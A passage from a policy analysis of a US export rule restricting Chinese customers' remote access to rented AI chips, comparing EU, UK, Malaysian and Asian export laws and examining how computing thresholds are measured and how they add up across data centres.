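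The narrow reading is stronger for ordinary commercial rentals. Providers can point to the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014. BIS also describes the control as new, and it would have had little need for it if the old rules had already covered the same deployments. The government's position is stronger where a provider knew that the work would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, because BIS had warned about such cases in May 2025.

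The uncertainty makes the 90-day deadline awkward, because a provider applying for a licence has to tell BIS that it has been serving covered customers on a large scale. If BIS believes some of this service was unlawful, it could use the application as evidence against the provider. Some providers may prefer to end the contract before February without telling BIS, which would reduce Chinese access but leave American officials knowing less about how much access there had been.

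### Data centres inside the United States

BIS's explanation is inconsistent about whether the rule covers American data centres. Its summary says that the restrictions apply to exports, reexports and transfers to "overseas data centers", and that their purpose is to control computing power in foreign data centres. But its description of § 744.24(a)(1) refers to data centres "wherever located", and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) accordingly reported that the rule covers data centres anywhere.

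The definitions in the EAR make it very unlikely that the rule covers a data centre in Virginia by itself. A supplier that drives a server from Texas to Virginia does not export it, and reexports and in-country transfers both end in a foreign country, so there is no transaction that could need a licence. "Wherever located" probably means that the foreign data centre can be in Japan or Germany as well as in a country with a high risk of diversion.

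An American data centre might still matter as part of a linked group. Suppose an American provider runs linked sites in Virginia and Johor, and the Beijing company uses 8 million TPP in Virginia and 5 million in Johor. The company's use in Johor is under the limit, but its combined use is over it. If BIS counts both sites, the provider's supplier would need a licence to send chips to Johor because of what the customer rents in Virginia. BIS should say whether it intends this. If it doesn't, an American provider can avoid the question by serving the customer entirely from Virginia, which would not reduce the customer's access to computing.

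### Shipments to five countries

A supplier now needs a licence to ship AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. This requirement does not depend on who the customers are or on the 12 million limit. BIS justifies it by citing the risk of diversion, which it calls "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restores the licence requirements that applied to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 before the AI Diffusion Rule.

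The licence requirement excludes companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. A supplier can therefore send chips to an American cloud provider's data centre in Johor without this licence, but needs one to supply a Singaporean competitor there. In return, the exporter or other party moving the chips must report the transactions, according to Morrison Foerster. Stan says the reports are monthly.

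The exclusion removes only the country requirement. If the American provider in Johor serves the Beijing company above the limit, the provider's supplier still needs a licence under the end-use control. The cases below assume that the supplier is sending covered chips and knows about the customers, and that the Beijing company's use is above the limit and not exempt.

| Provider and location | Customers | Licence under the end-use control? | Licence for the destination? |
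|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean, in Malaysia | None covered | No | Yes |
| Singaporean, in Malaysia | Beijing company | Yes | Yes |
| American, in Malaysia | None covered | No | No, if the exporter reports |
| American, in Malaysia | Beijing company | Yes | No, if the exporter reports |
| Japanese, in Japan | Beijing company | Yes | No |
| American, in Virginia | Beijing company | Apparently not | No |

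BIS also closed off a route in which a company designs its own AI chips and orders them from a factory abroad instead of buying finished ones. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. If the designer is not on an approved or authorised list, the rule leaves them fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. BIS directs the change at designers in places where AI chips require a licence, which now seem to include Singapore as well as Shanghai.

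BIS also said the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond by restricting imports from them, adding licence requirements for chips or lowering their status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions would be the harshest of these for a country like Malaysia, because they could hurt manufacturers that have nothing to do with data centres.

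BIS's summary does not explain how Washington would distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that lacks the legal powers or staff to stop it. Without such a test, the threat gives partner governments a reason to be seen to act, but they cannot tell which laws or inspections would be enough.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS issued the rule, but according to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, ordered it and wrote the text. Shortly before the press release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the Commerce Department was completing the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics. Both accounts can be true if Commerce officials finished a text that others had drafted.

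Export control specialists noticed the wording. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The authorship probably makes little difference to the rule's legal force, since BIS issued it under the Commerce Department's authority, but it may affect how well the rule works. The rule's named contacts for questions are BIS officials, who will have to explain how a text they may not have drafted counts TPP across linked data centres. A government in Singapore or Brazil that wants changes also has to work out whether BIS can agree to them.

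The 132-page rule took effect before the public could comment. Johnson reports that the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act as its authority for skipping prior notice, and that agencies often reserve such "interim final" rules for emergencies. The practical argument for skipping notice was that a published proposal would have given suppliers months to ship servers to Malaysia and customers months to sign contracts. But it also meant that nobody outside government could point out the unclear threshold before companies had to comply with it. Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had generally expected some of the changes but not others, and that the unexpected ones will have major implications.

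Comments are due by 19 January 2027, about four weeks before data centres with existing Chinese customers must have their licences. Many providers will therefore have to decide how to count their customers' computing before BIS responds to the comments.

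## Finding the gaps in other countries' laws

The US remote access rule applies to a data centre in Frankfurt or Johor only because the United States claims authority over the chips inside it. A provider that ignores the rule may lose access to new American chips, but German or Malaysian officials can stop it only if it has also broken local law. Usually it has not, because export laws outside the United States mostly cover goods that leave the country and software or technical knowledge sent abroad, and renting out a chip usually involves neither.

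The table compares seven jurisdictions, with a separate row for the Netherlands because it adds its own controls to the EU's. "Unsettled" means no source settles the point.

| Jurisdiction | Exports of AI chips | Remote use of a chip | Duty on cloud providers to identify foreign customers | Power to restrict a service without a UN or regional sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Licence at TPP 6,000 or more (2025 list) | Usually outside the law; possible technical assistance in weapons cases | None in export law | Not at EU level; some member states have powers |
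| Netherlands | EU level, plus national controls on chipmaking machines | As in the EU | None in export law | Unsettled |
| United Kingdom | Licence under an entry aimed at AI training chips | Usually outside the law | None in export law | Yes, through its own sanctions |
| Japan | Licence for listed chips; AI chip level unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes, for service transactions with non-residents |
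| South Korea | Licence for listed chips; AI chip level unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes for goods; unsettled for computing |
| Taiwan | Licence for listed chips; AI chip level unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes for goods; unsettled for computing |
| Singapore | Licence for listed chips; AI chip level unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Yes for goods; unsettled for computing |
| Malaysia | Notice at TPP 4,800, or less for dense chips, if there is a link to weapons of mass destruction | Not covered by the 2025 directive | None in the directive | Unsettled |

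### Why EU law usually misses a rental

The EU's main export law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation because it covers items with both civil and military uses. It applies directly in every member state. Suppose a provider in Frankfurt rents several hundred servers to the Beijing internet company.

The regulation's definition of an export, which EU Monitor reproduces, has four parts. Three are customs procedures for goods, and they don't apply because the servers stay in Frankfurt. The fourth is the electronic transmission of software or technology to a destination outside the EU, which includes making software or technology available in electronic form to people there. The Beijing company gets the use of a chip, which is neither software nor technology, and the regulation has no category for such use.

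Other things do cross the border during a rental and need checking, including any instructions the provider sends. The EU list controls technology for the "use" of AI computers only if it is "required" for that use. The *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which shares much of the EU list's vocabulary, defines "required" technology as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. A guide to logging in would not qualify, and the EU list exempts information in the public domain. Confidential advice on making hundreds of servers work at full speed as one machine might qualify.

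The provider could not easily rely on the exemption for basic operating information either. That exemption covers information about goods that are not controlled, or whose export the authorities have approved. A server that has always been in Frankfurt is controlled and has no export approval. As under the old American opinions, a provider that helps its customer run the job takes a greater legal risk than one that provides only the machine.

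The provider may also let the customer use its software online. Lawyers disagree about whether this is an export, because the words "making available" could cover software that a customer uses without downloading. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association of technology companies, proposed guidelines under which no export occurs as long as the user neither receives the software nor gets access to its code, but national authorities do not have to follow them. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) had argued that the United States and the UK already took this view, citing the American opinions of 2009 to 2014 and a case study in British guidance. AmCham EU, an American business group, complained in *Enhancing clarity on export controls in cloud computing* (2025) that it was unclear how the regulation applied to cloud services and that member states might interpret it differently.

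That dispute has limited relevance to AI chips because they are not software. A strict member state could require a licence for the provider's own controlled software, but a customer that rents a bare server usually brings its own program.

When the training run ends, the Beijing company downloads the model. The electronics and computer chapters of the EU's 2025 list have no entry for trained model weights, so the model's size or capability alone does not make this transfer subject to a licence.

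The phrase "remote access" can be misleading here. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) lists remote access and cloud engineering tools among the intangible transfers that exporters should check. The usual risk with these tools is that an engineer abroad opens controlled design files on a European server. The engineer then receives controlled technology, but a customer training its own model on the same server may not receive any.

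### Technical assistance

The other possible route is the regulation's control on technical assistance, which EU law defines broadly. The definition in *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022), part of the sanctions against Russia, covers technical support for repairs, development, manufacture, testing and maintenance, "or any other technical service". The Dual-Use Regulation uses the same definition. A regulator could argue that renting out computing power is a technical service, though a customer who rents a bare server is getting equipment more than support.

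Even if that argument succeeded, few rentals would need a licence. Article 8 of the Dual-Use Regulation requires one only if the assistance relates to a listed item and the national authority has told the provider that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, missiles that can deliver them, or certain military uses. A provider that already knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Training a commercial chatbot for a Chinese company triggers neither the licence requirement nor the duty to notify.

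The military part is even weaker for Chinese customers, because its main test depends on an arms embargo. The regulation counts only embargoes imposed by decisions of the Council, the UN Security Council or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The EU's embargo on China is a political declaration its leaders made in 1989, so it is doubtful that China meets the definition. The American list of arms-embargoed countries does include China.

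The EU can go further through sanctions. In 2025 the Council of the European Union tightened its ban on dual-use exports to named entities under the Belarus sanctions, and its Russia sanctions restrict technical assistance without requiring proof of a weapons project. In October 2025 the EU also restricted the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to Russia, so it has a precedent for a rule on rented computing. But all member states must agree to sanctions, and a measure against large Chinese technology companies would be much harder to agree on than one against Russia.

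### What the 2025 EU list covers

The EU tightened its controls on the chips themselves. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more under entry 3A501.a.16, and computers that contain them under entry 4A507. It took effect on 15 November 2025.

It also marked a change in how the EU makes its list, which had mostly copied what international export control groups agreed. The main group for this kind of technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* notes that the Netherlands, the UK and other countries had meanwhile adopted their own controls. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the new list includes items that the EU's member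 states endorsed but the international groups could not unanimously agree on. The AI chip entry shows that governments can coordinate a control without waiting for every member of an older forum to agree.

The EU's level is higher than the 4,800 in the American and Malaysian texts, and the difference affects older chips. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, which is above the Malaysian level but below the EU's. An H200, at about 15,800, is far above both. An exporter of A100 servers would still have to check an older EU entry, 4A003.b, which measures performance at 64-bit precision and might cover a server with eight A100s.

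A mistake in the EU text makes this harder to follow. According to its technical note, a chip can reach 6,000 with 750 trillion operations at 8 bits, which is correct, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits, which comes to only 4,800. The second figure should be 375 trillion. The Malaysian annex uses 300 trillion as its 16-bit example for a level of 4,800, so the EU's drafters probably copied an older text and updated only one of the two numbers. The formula should prevail over the example, but an A100 exporter could reasonably be confused.

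The EU entry also has no test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Malaysia covers a data centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 if its density is at least 5.92. One with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 7.5, so Malaysia's text would cover it and the EU's AI chip entry would not. Density tests make it harder to avoid a control by splitting one large chip into several small ones.

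These figures come from the 2025 list, which the Commission has since replaced. AEB's *Check your material master* reports that a new version took effect on 20 November 2026, one day after the American remote access rule, and expanded the range of integrated circuits under 3A501. AEB, which sells export control software, does not say whether the 6,000 level changed. Its summary mentions chips, machines and materials but no control on rented computing.

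### What member states can add

The Dual-Use Regulation leaves some decisions to national governments. For example, Article 4(3) lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter has grounds to suspect a weapons or military use. The European Commission (2026) records that Italy and Latvia have adopted this stricter test and the Netherlands has not. A Dutch exporter of an unlisted chip therefore needs a licence on this ground only if it knows of the use or the authorities have told it.

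The Netherlands is stricter about the machines that make chips. In 2023 it introduced national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, the speciality of the Dutch company ASML, and it has since widened them. Dutch law also has a Strategic Services Act, which covers brokering, technical assistance and the transfer of software and technology. The Act's name doesn't mean that it controls cloud computing.

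Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that once the Commission has published one member state's national list, other member states can impose licence requirements on the same items under Article 10(1). If the Netherlands listed a weaker AI chip, Germany could act on that listing without first writing its own. However, this mechanism covers exports of items, so it would not help much with cloud rentals of chips unless the EU first changed what counts as an export.

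### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU with an older version of the EU's dual-use export law. According to the UK government's list, controls in Great Britain still rest on the EU's 2009 regulation, as amended since, while the EU's 2021 regulation applies in Northern Ireland. A provider with data centres in London and Belfast therefore works under two export laws. Both cover the electronic transfer of software and technology, including making them available to someone abroad.

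The UK has a national entry for AI chips, PL9013.a.4. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025) announces new technical parameters for it, aimed at the chips "most suitable for AI training". The entry's purpose is close to that of the American and EU entries, but an exporter cannot assume that its parameters are set at the same level.

A cloud rental in London falls outside the law for largely the same reasons as one in Frankfurt. According to a general guide from Global Sanctions, software provided as an online service is not usually an export if no executable software changes hands, which is consistent with the British case study that DIGITALEUROPE cited. The UK has one advantage over the EU with Chinese customers. Its controls on items for military use have included China since 2022, so it does not have to argue about the status of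 the 1989 declaration. However, these controls still apply only if there is an export or controlled assistance.

The UK could close the gap for particular customers faster than the EU could. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers sanction a country or a named company without waiting for the UN or the EU, and the sanctions can restrict services as well as goods. Ministers would have to justify the measure on grounds such as national security or foreign policy. They have not used the Act to stop ordinary computing rentals to companies like Alibaba.

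### Malaysia's permit is narrower than its announcement

Malaysia restricted trade in AI chips on 14 July 2025. AFP's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025) quoted the investment, trade and industry ministry as saying that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance US-origin chips now needed a permit, but the legal text does not quite match that description.

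Malaysia's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, 2025) requires anyone exporting, transhipping or bringing AI chips in transit to notify the ministry at least 30 days beforehand, but only if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are for a "restricted activity". This means work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or transactions with people engaged in such work. The ministry then decides whether to permit the shipment. The applicant must also provide a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated, so the Malaysian process relies partly on an American decision.

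*Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, reads the directive in the same narrow way, so that an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction need not give notice. The firm also notes that the directive covers AI chips of any origin, although the ministry's statement referred to American ones. It left open whether the ministry would in practice demand notice for every shipment. Companies face fines of up to 20 million ringgit for breaking the rule knowingly and up to 10 million for doing so unintentionally.

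This leaves a large gap even for physical chips. If a trader sends H200 servers from Johor to a shopping website in Shenzhen and has no reason to suspect a weapons link, the directive's wording does not require notice. American law would still require a licence. The ministry's statement suggests that it intended to stop such shipments, but a prosecutor would have to rely on the directive's wording or on another offence.

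Malaysia's 2025 directive covers chips that leave the country or pass through it, so it does not apply to the ordinary business of renting out servers that stay in a Johor data centre. It does not mention remote use, and it gives the ministry no information about who is using the chips. The data centre law that Malaysia was considering in November 2026 could therefore matter more than the directive.

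The Strategic Trade Act, which the directive relies on, also seems a poor basis for blocking a service to a named Chinese company. Malaysia has long said that it recognises UN sanctions but not other states' unilateral sanctions. It could pass a data centre law for its own reasons, but presenting that law as enforcement of an American list would be politically awkward.

### Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore

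All four governments require permission to export listed strategic goods, and their lists include electronics and computers. No source shows whether they apply the EU threshold of 6,000, the American threshold of 4,800 or another threshold to AI chips. A government negotiating a common threshold should start by asking each of them for the exact entry on its list.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act has the most promising structure for controlling rentals. Article 48 covers exports of listed goods. Article 25 covers supplying listed technology abroad or to a non-resident, so the customer's residence matters as well as where the technology goes. Because Japanese law treats computer programs as technology, a Tokyo provider may need permission from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to give the Beijing company a listed program.

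The provider must still supply technology for the controls to apply, and computing time on a bare server does not clearly count as that. No source settles whether METI would treat it as a technology transaction. In October 2025, the ministry widened its controls on unlisted items that might contribute to conventional weapons, but those controls also apply only to an export of goods or a supply of technology.

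Article 25 also gives the government a way around this difficulty. It can require permission for service transactions with non-residents when it joins international efforts for peace or decides that Japan's own peace and security require it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Japan used its powers over services to restrict accounting and management consulting for Russian customers. It could probably restrict large computing rentals in the same way. There is no sign that the cabinet has adopted such a restriction for Chinese companies, and without one, this power does not stop a Tokyo provider from renting to them.

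South Korea's Foreign Trade Act covers strategic goods and the electronic transfer of listed technology. It also requires a "situational" permit for unlisted goods that might end up in weapons. After 2022 the government extended this requirement to hundreds of types of goods bound for Russia and Belarus, which shows that it can restrict goods bound for a named country without a UN sanction. The Act's definition of trade also includes some services, but it is unsettled whether those services include rented computing or whether the government could restrict it in the same way.

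Taiwan can also act against named companies. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list of entities to which Taiwanese firms may not ship strategic high-tech goods without a permit. The listing clearly matters if a Taiwanese company sells Huawei a server. But a company that keeps the server in Taipei and rents it to Huawei ships nothing, and no source settles whether the trade law applies to the rental. A separate Taiwanese law on dealings with mainland China might give the government another way to intervene.

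Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers goods and the electronic transmission of listed software and technology. Singapore Customs' *Amendments to Strategic Goods (Control) Order (SGCO)* (2025) records that Singapore revised its control list in October 2025. Singapore also restricted exports of electronics and computers to Russia in 2022 without a UN mandate. It is unclear whether Singapore could use existing law to stop a Singaporean provider from renting chips to a Chinese company. The trusted access arrangements it was exploring in November 2026 would concern Singaporean firms' access to American chips, and would not by themselves create an offence under Singaporean law.

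### Who has to know the customer

The EU, British and Malaysian export control rules do not impose a general duty on cloud providers to identify foreign customers. But sanctions laws can prohibit supplying money or other resources to a listed person, so a large provider will check its customers' names against a sanctions list.

A sanctions check doesn't show where a customer's parent company is based, which the American headquarters test depends on. If a Beijing company rents computing power through a Singaporean subsidiary and neither is under sanctions, the check finds nothing. The US rule still requires the cloud provider to look into the subsidiary's ownership, but local export law may give the provider no power to demand the documents. The provider can make them a condition of the contract, though data-protection law may limit how it shares personal details with American officials.

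### The same rental from Tokyo, Frankfurt and Johor

Suppose that in December 2026 the Beijing company asks for quotes to rent 1,000 H200 chips for one year. It wants bare servers to train a language model for its customers, and nothing suggests a military use. Three providers reply, one each in Tokyo, Frankfurt and Johor. Each is locally owned, has no other covered customers and already has the chips in its data centre.

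Under local law alone, the provider in Frankfurt can probably sign without a licence. No goods leave Germany, the customer brings its own program, and there is no weapons use to trigger the control on technical assistance. The Foreign Trade and Payments Act still lets the German government restrict an individual transaction with a foreign party to protect essential security interests, but the provider does not have to ask for permission in advance.

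The provider in Johor can sign too, because the 2025 directive applies only when chips leave or pass through Malaysia. The answer is less certain in Tokyo, where METI might treat the deal as a technology transaction if the provider supplied listed programs or confidential technical help. A plain rental seems more likely to fall outside the Act, but the provider would be wise to ask METI in writing.

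Adding US law changes the result in all three cities. The chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, above the US limit of 12 million, so each data centre's owner or operator would need a licence from BIS. The 90-day period for existing services does not apply because the customer is new.

| | Tokyo | Frankfurt | Johor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local licence for the rental | Unsettled, probably not | Probably not | Not under the 2025 directive |
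| US licence to serve the Beijing company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US destination licence for more AI chips, if the provider turns the company away | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows how unevenly the American rule treats the three providers. Malaysia faces the tightest American control and has the least local law it can use to show that its providers are complying.

Local law also affects how the American rule can be enforced. If the Frankfurt provider breaks it, BIS could penalise the provider or restrict its future supplies. But if the rental is lawful in Germany, German export officers would have no clear offence to investigate and little basis for searching the data centre. They might also have to consider a German rule that forbids residents from declaring support for a foreign boycott of another country. An end-use condition on large rentals is probably not a boycott of China, but a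 contract that promised to refuse all Chinese customers would be riskier.

The Beijing company could also stay under the American limit by renting 700 chips from each of the three providers instead of 1,000 from one. Each contract comes to about 11 million TPP and the three data centres are not linked, so none of the providers would need a US licence for the service. Together they would supply 2,100 chips and about 33 million TPP. None of the local export laws clearly requires any of the providers to report its contract or ask about the other two.

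## Setting a common computing threshold

Germany, Japan and Malaysia could each copy the American limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) into national law and still end up with different rules, because each would have to decide which chips count, whose use to add together, and whether to count across one building or the whole country. Governments that want a common threshold therefore need to agree on what it measures before they negotiate its size.

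### From one chip to 12 million

The formula in the US control list is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Advertised operations per second already include this doubling, so readers can multiply that figure, in trillions, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each input. A longer bit length allows more precise numbers.

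Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that rate by the bit length gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,832. The chip runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. When a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the definition of TPP excludes it.

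| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) × bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 86 |

Commercial deals can far exceed the limit. ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway through a contract between its Singaporean subsidiary and the British provider Nscale, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Those chips total at least 72 million TPP, or six times the limit.

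A single cabinet of the newest chips is close to the limit. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in cabinets of 72, which total about 10.1 million TPP at the speed it advertises for training. The speed it advertises for running models, 50,000 trillion operations a second per chip, relies on a compression feature and brings the total to 14.4 million TPP. BIS would have to say which figure counts, because that determines whether a customer can rent one cabinet without a licence.

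### Speed and total computation

TPP measures how fast chips can work, but the size of the model someone could train with them also depends on how long the chips run and how much of their peak speed the training uses.

At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Real training runs achieve only a share of this peak speed, called utilisation, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. In 2024, Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, the chips would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 33 million seconds, or 386 days. A run of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years.

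Lower precision shortens these times. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so for the same TPP a chip can do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16.

| Precision | Peak operations per second at 12 million TPP | Time to 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation | Time to 10²⁶ at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 8-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 193 days | 5.3 years |
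| 4-bit | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 96 days | 2.6 years |

The lower rows are optimistic. Most developers keep some of the calculation at higher precision, and utilisation tends to fall at lower precision because memory and network links do not speed up with the arithmetic. The newest chips also gain most of their speed at 4 bits, so their TPP overstates their speed at 16 bits.

Even so, a cluster at the limit can train a useful model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same TPP. A cluster at the limit, with 758 of these chips, would take 153 days to do the same training. DeepSeek actually used 2,048 chips, about 32 million TPP, so renting that cluster would have required a licence. Training at the limit would have taken about three months longer.

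The limit also applies regardless of how long a rental lasts. A customer that rents 3,000 H100s for 30 days exceeds it with 90,000 chip-days of computing, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it with 255,500. The Institute for Security and Technology describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking separate shipments to managing the accumulation and use of computing over time. A threshold in chip-hours, weighted by TPP, would fit that description better. But a customer could cross such a threshold mid-contract, whereas a provider can check a capacity limit before signing.

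### Why the existing numbers don't match

Governments already use at least ten different figures for AI computing. The last column converts each into H100s where possible, using 16-bit precision for the 10²⁰ figure.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 TPP, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | One chip | US and Malaysian chip controls | 0.3 for the first figure |
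| 6,000 TPP | One chip | EU list of 2025 | 0.4 |
| 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | One chip; both values must be lower | US case-by-case review of sales to China and Macau | 1.3 on TPP |
| 12 million TPP | Capacity for covered customers at one data centre or linked group | US remote access rule | 758 |
| 26.9 million TPP a year | Chips shipped to one owner | AI Diffusion Rule, exemption for small orders | 1,700 |
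| 790 million TPP | Chips installed in one country, 2025 to 2027 | AI Diffusion Rule, default country limit | 50,000 |
| 633 million TPP, rising to 5,064 million | Chips one approved company may install in one country | AI Diffusion Rule, company limit | 40,000 to 320,000 |
| 10²⁰ operations per second | Peak speed of one cluster | US executive order of 2023, since revoked | 101,000 |
| 10²⁵ operations | Total computation used to train a model | EU AI Act | Depends on time |
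| 10²⁶ operations | Total computation used to train a model | The same executive order; AI Diffusion Rule | Depends on time |

The chip-level figures also affect any total that a government calculates from them. Suppose a customer rents 500 H100s and 1,000 A100s in Frankfurt. Under the American definition, all 1,500 chips count and the total is 12.9 million TPP, which is over the 12 million limit. If Germany adopted the same limit but counted only chips above the EU's level of 6,000, the A100s would be excluded and the total would be 7.9 million, so the rental would fall under the limit.

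The limits in the AI Diffusion Rule applied to whoever owned the chips, whether or not the owner used them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) exempted 26.9 million TPP a year, an amount meant to keep orders well below what the most advanced models need. But an owner that used the full exemption for three years would have accumulated 80.7 million TPP. A limit on annual purchases therefore permits much more computing than a limit of the same size on what a customer can use at one time.

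The company limits are more informative because BIS explained how it set them. It estimated how large a cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced models, and set the limits about 12 months behind that. For the last quarter of 2026, the figure was 4,273 million TPP, or 356 times the 12 million TPP limit in the remote access rule. Even if BIS's estimate was several times too high, a 12 million TPP cluster is far too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. The remote access limit makes more sense as a restriction on running models, adapting existing ones or training smaller ones. BIS lists "training or running" as uses it wants to prevent, but a single limit cannot suit both well.

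The AI Diffusion Rule also restricted rentals, but it set the limit by total computation. Some chip owners had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside a group of favoured countries enough computing to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, would take about 514 million TPP. By that measure, the current threshold for Chinese customers is about 43 times stricter than the earlier one for customers from countries such as Brazil.

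The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities, which gives its developer extra duties to assess and reduce risks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. A low threshold is tolerable here because a company that crosses it can still sell its model. Under a licensing threshold, a company can lose access to chips altogether, so there is no reason to expect the same number to suit both laws.

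The EU and American rules also count computation differently. The AI Act includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, while the AI Diffusion Rule included later fine-tuning but excluded data collection and curation. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate synthetic training data with an older model. The EU total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The American total would probably have been 9 × 10²⁴.

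### How separate limits add up

If five countries copied the American rule exactly, the Beijing company could add matching rentals in two more places to those in Tokyo, Frankfurt and Johor, for a total of 3,500 chips, or 55 million TPP. As one cluster, those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 84 days. Identical thresholds don't prevent this, because each country or data centre counts rentals separately.

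How much the customer gains depends on the work. Chips training one large model have to combine their results after every step, and a step may take only seconds. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and sending that much data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost 11 minutes. Chips in five separate data centres would spend nearly all their time waiting if they exchanged full results at every step.

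Developers are working to reduce this penalty. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres because of limits on power and cooling, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to join sites across regions. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* lists a July 2026 RAND report on pooling Europe's computing for distributed training. But companies that join sites this way control the networks between them, while a customer renting from five unrelated providers usually doesn't. If that customer arranged fast links, BIS might treat the sites as linked and count their computing power together.

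Running a finished model does not require such links. The customer can put a copy of the model in each data centre and send each request to whichever one has room, so five sites serve about five times as many users as one. DeepSeek disclosed that on one day in late February 2025, its entire online service peaked at 278 servers of eight H800s each. That is 2,224 chips, or 35.2 million TPP. Three rentals of about 11.7 million TPP each, all below the limit, could have carried it. Demand for AI has grown a great deal since then, but models have also become much more efficient.

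Chinese developers may now have more use for this arrangement. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that these developers may move training to China and run their models on chips overseas. A limit per data centre would be least effective against that strategy.

The line between training and running models has also become less clear. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in *The H20 Problem* that running models has become central to training and improving them. A developer may have a model attempt thousands of tasks, grade the results and train on the best ones. The attempts can happen in separate data centres because the developer only needs to collect their results. Small rentals in several countries could therefore contribute to training a model in the developer's own country, even if nobody could train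 it across those sites directly.

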